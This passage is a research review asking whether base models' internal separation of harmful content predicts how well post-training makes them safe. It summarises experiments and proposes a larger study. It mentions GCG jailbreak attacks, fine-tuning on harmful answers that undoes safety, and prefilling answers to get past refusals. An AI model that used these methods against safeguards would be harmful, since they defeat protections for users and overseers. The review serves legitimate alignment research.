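Post-training gives a more direct test. Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning on instructions and code, and direct preference optimisation on a general set of ranked answers, to models trained on data that was up to 20% 4chan.

| 4chan data | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
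|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The differences after supervised fine-tuning are at most about two points and could be noise, but those after preference training are large. Including 4chan data barely raised the loss, which was 2.71 for the clean model and 2.73 for the model with 10% 4chan data. These results are the best evidence so far that pretraining can make a model easier to align.

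Better separation may not be the reason. 4chan posts have a recognisable style, so a model might learn them as a distinct kind of text that preference training can suppress. That would explain why toxicity fell further in these models, but not why it ended well below that of a model trained without 4chan data.

A jailbreak test adds little evidence. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply, on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. This 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about five points. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's text more than the clean model's, which alone could make its answers less harmful.

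The study therefore doesn't show how alignability changes with separability. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan data, but the probe comparison covers only 0% and 25%. If probe accuracy also peaks at about 10%, the results support the hypothesis well. If it keeps rising up to 25%, then beyond 10% the models with better separation are harder to steer. The models' accuracy at labelling ToxiGen statements, when prompted with four examples, kept improving as the share of 4chan data grew, which hints at the second pattern. Fitting the same probes to all 12 models would show which pattern holds and take little compute.

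### Starting safety data at different times

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only safe text until the researchers added safety data, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. The safety data consisted of examples of refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, which is equivalent to adding the safety data at 100%. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful pages to teach the model to predict the tag when a text was harmful.

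The researchers trained probes on final-layer activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web passages. The earliest start gave the highest AUROC, both in base models and after instruction tuning. The effect was clear with tags but slight without them.

To measure behaviour, the researchers generated text in two ways. Ordinary decoding samples each token from the ten most likely. Tag-guided decoding follows ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half that the harm tag is most likely to follow. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model.

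| Test | Ordinary decoding | Tag-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The separation score agreed with the results for tag-guided decoding but not for ordinary decoding, and even the agreement for tag-guided decoding disappeared under attack. For ordinary decoding, the score still identified the worst model, though not the best. Separability fell with later starts, and the base model trained only on safe text had the lowest score and was also the least safe.

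The agreement with tag-guided decoding is also weaker evidence than it looks. The probe's labels come from GPT-4o-mini's safety scores, and the tags mark pages that the researchers classed as harmful, presumably using the same scores, so both measures depend on how well the model predicts one set of annotations. To predict a harm tag, a model needs final-layer activations that raise the tag's probability, and the probe reads that layer.

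Models that started earlier also saw more safety data. A model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% trained on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing matters in its own right because more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That is a reasonable defence of their results under ordinary decoding, but not of their separability results, because separability rose steadily with the amount of safety data. Differences in general ability are a smaller concern, since average benchmark scores ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, though the earliest start also had the highest average.

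### Competing cues in fine-tuning

Separation might also be a poor predictor of behaviour after post-training because a model can learn to refuse alarming words instead of harmful requests, as in the earlier example with "steal". Its behaviour may then depend on how easy harm is to detect compared with alarming wording.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on grammar. They took five models that had no safety training and fine-tuned them to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each of 20 tasks, a target feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, determined the correct answer. A competing cue, such as whether the sentence begins with a word like "often", usually gave the same answer. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training sentences with counterexamples, which had the cue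 but were ungrammatical. For each task, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model solved the task almost perfectly.

They measured how easy each feature was to extract by its codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels in the method of Voita and Titov. Relative extractability is

*R* = (codelength of the competing cue) / (codelength of the target)

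A high *R* means the target is easy to extract compared with the cue. The table gives rank correlations with the share of counterexamples that the model needed.

| Model | Relative extractability | Codelength of the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

When the target was relatively easy to extract, the models needed fewer counterexamples. The ease of extracting the target alone predicted this much less well, and for GPT-2, the model most like today's base models, it had no predictive value. GPT-2 also has the weakest correlation in the middle column. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.77 to −0.07.

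Lovering and colleagues computed the codelengths by fine-tuning the whole network rather than by fitting a probe to frozen activations, so their predictor already measured how quickly the network learns a feature during fine-tuning. That makes a correlation with later fine-tuning less surprising. The correlations also compare tasks within a model, so they don't show that *R* can rank models. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link.

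The pattern extends to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs instead of on correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive film reviews when a target feature was present and negative ones when it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the competing cue was the word "review". When the two features always occurred together in training, models whose target was relatively easy to extract did better on test prompts with only one of the features.

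Harder targets again required more counterexamples. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before the model correctly handled prompts that contained only the cue. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed even on prompts with neither feature, so these figures cover only runs where training broadly worked.

Applied to harm, the idea can reverse a ranking of base models. In this invented example, the competing cue is the presence of alarming words:

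| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Codelength for harm | 60 bits | 50 bits |
| Codelength for alarming words | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Relative extractability of harm | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Harm is easier to extract from Model B's activations, so B would score higher on any ordinary separation measure. But alarming words are even easier to extract from B than harm is. If Lovering and colleagues are right, B would therefore need more harmless requests with alarming words in its safety data before it learned to refuse based on harm. Nobody has tested this prediction for refusals. The test would be easy to add to a study of alignability because it only requires fitting a second set of probes to the same texts.

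### Safety that is easier to undo

A model can behave well straight after post-training and still lose that behaviour quickly. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. They trained one on safe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the other on harmful answers to the same prompts and then on the safe ones. Both versions then complied with fewer than 0.5% of HarmBench requests on average, so a behavioural test could hardly distinguish them.

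The researchers then trained both versions on harmful answers again. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests the models complied with, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Safe training only, after 200 harmful examples | Earlier harmful training, after 200 | Safe training only, after 1,000 | Earlier harmful training, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
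| 4 billion | 32.9 | 44.8 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7 billion | 43.3 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 51.5 |

Safety was easier to undo in the versions with earlier harmful training, at least at first. The difference was clearest in the two smaller models after 200 examples. In the largest model, the results varied by more than seven points between runs, so a four-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

Before this last step, Yang and colleagues also examined the activations while the models were still refusing. For each layer, they listed the 20 vocabulary items that the activations most favoured, and another language model counted how many named a harmful goal or a means to it. For a request about deceiving people by email, "phishing" would count. Earlier harmful training raised the average count slightly at every model size, by about 0.07 items per list in the smallest model, 0.11 in the middle one and 0.07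 in the largest.

The middle model had the largest rise in the count and the largest gap in compliance after 200 examples, but the smallest gap after 1,000. Three models are too few to support a correlation, and earlier harmful training could have separately caused the rise in the count and the gap in compliance.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to align. The harmful answers in this experiment taught the model to answer harmful requests, which 4chan posts don't do. The outcomes also differ, since Li and colleagues measured toxicity after post-training, while this experiment measured how well safe behaviour survived an attack on it. The count of harmful words isn't a separation score, because it has no harmless class to compare with. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure durability as a separate outcome,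 because two base models could be equally safe after post-training and differ in how long that lasts.

### Separability in the weights

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* looks for separability in the weights and finds that it mostly appears during post-training. The study estimates how much each weight contributes to producing harmful answers, then sets the most important ones to zero, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. If harmful generation is separable in this sense, zeroing these weights should make harmfulness fall sharply while accuracy on factual questions stays almost the same.

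The researchers started each answer with the opening words of a harmful one to get past refusals. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, removing weights cut harmfulness by 92.2% while lowering factual accuracy by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the base model, the best reduction within that accuracy limit was 47.5%. Some Qwen base models did better, but these already refused some requests.

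The study also tested OLMo-3-7B after each stage of post-training, this time disabling refusal as well. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 0.10, harmfulness could be reduced by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1% after preference training and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. Each stage adds other training too, so the comparison can't show that preference training itself caused the increase. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed no such separability once refusal was disabled, so instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce it.

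By contrast, Weng and colleagues found that harm probes on activations didn't improve systematically after post-training. The two findings are compatible because recognising harm and producing it are different abilities. Models that had lost the weights for generating harmful content could still mostly detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

A forecast based on a base model's activations therefore uses information about only one of the things that post-training works with. How harmful generation is organised depends heavily on the training itself. If one model is tested after supervised fine-tuning and another after preference training, the difference in training method could easily affect the results more than any difference between the base models.

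### Designing an adequate test

Testing the alignability hypothesis requires many more base models than any of these studies compared. A researcher could rank base models by separation score and again by safety after post-training. The table gives the two-sided p-value, which is the chance that two unrelated rankings would match or reverse each other at least this closely.

| Number of base models | The rankings agree perfectly | Two neighbouring models are swapped |
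|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a score unrelated to safety has a 2/24 chance, or 0.083, of matching or reversing the safety ranking perfectly. Even if separability had matched safety perfectly across Sam and colleagues' four starting times, the result would have missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If a researcher tries ten scores that are unrelated to safety and to each other, the chance that at least one gives a perfect match or reversal rises to about 58%. The researcher therefore has to choose the score, the texts, the layers and the main outcome before post-training any model.

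General ability is the hardest thing to control for. Let *r*ₛₒ be the correlation between separation and the safety outcome, *r*ₛₐ the correlation between separation and ability, and *r*ₒₐ the correlation between the outcome and ability. The correlation that remains after controlling for ability is

(*r*ₛₒ − *r*ₛₐ*r*ₒₐ) / √((1 − *r*ₛₐ²)(1 − *r*ₒₐ²))

If all three correlations are 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.21/0.51, or about 0.41. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size takes about 45 models, compared with 14 for a correlation of 0.7. It is more efficient to pretrain models that differ in how they represent harm but have similar ability, as Li and colleagues did.

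A study along these lines could work as follows:

1. Pretrain at least 30 base models of one or two sizes. Vary the share of toxic text, the total amount of text and the random seed independently of one another.
2. Include a second way of changing separation, such as adding pages that discuss toxic language without being toxic. If separation is what matters, both methods should improve the results of post-training. If only toxic text helps, something else about that text is probably responsible.
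3. Score every base model on the same matched texts. Score an unrelated concept, such as formality, in the same way, along with the alarming words that might compete with harm.
4. Put all the models through one post-training recipe, with the same examples in the same order. Repeat it with about three seeds and average the results for each base model.
5. Measure harmful compliance, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. Then measure compliance again after a fixed amount of further training on harmless data, and after a fixed amount on harmful data.
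6. Test whether the separation score improves predictions for models left out of the analysis, compared with predictions from size, ability and the base model's own harmfulness.

Ten base models with five post-training runs each provide ten independent comparisons between separation and safety, not fifty, because repeating post-training doesn't add base models. Models that share a pretraining run, such as successive checkpoints, also aren't independent, since they tend to resemble one another closely.

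The last step includes the base model's harmfulness because models start from different levels. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model with 10% 4chan data began eight points more toxic on ToxiGen than the clean one, so its toxicity had more room to decrease. Reporting only the decrease would have exaggerated its advantage, and reporting only the final level would not have shown how much the training changed it.

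The compute required is manageable for small models. Each of Li and colleagues' pretraining runs took up to 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, so 30 such runs would take up to about 5,800 GPU-hours. One of Sam and colleagues' models took roughly 5,000. Models this small are better suited to testing toxic continuations than refusals, because they may follow instructions too poorly for their refusals to be informative. It would be sensible to run the full study on small models, commit to a prediction based on the results, and then test it on a few larger models.
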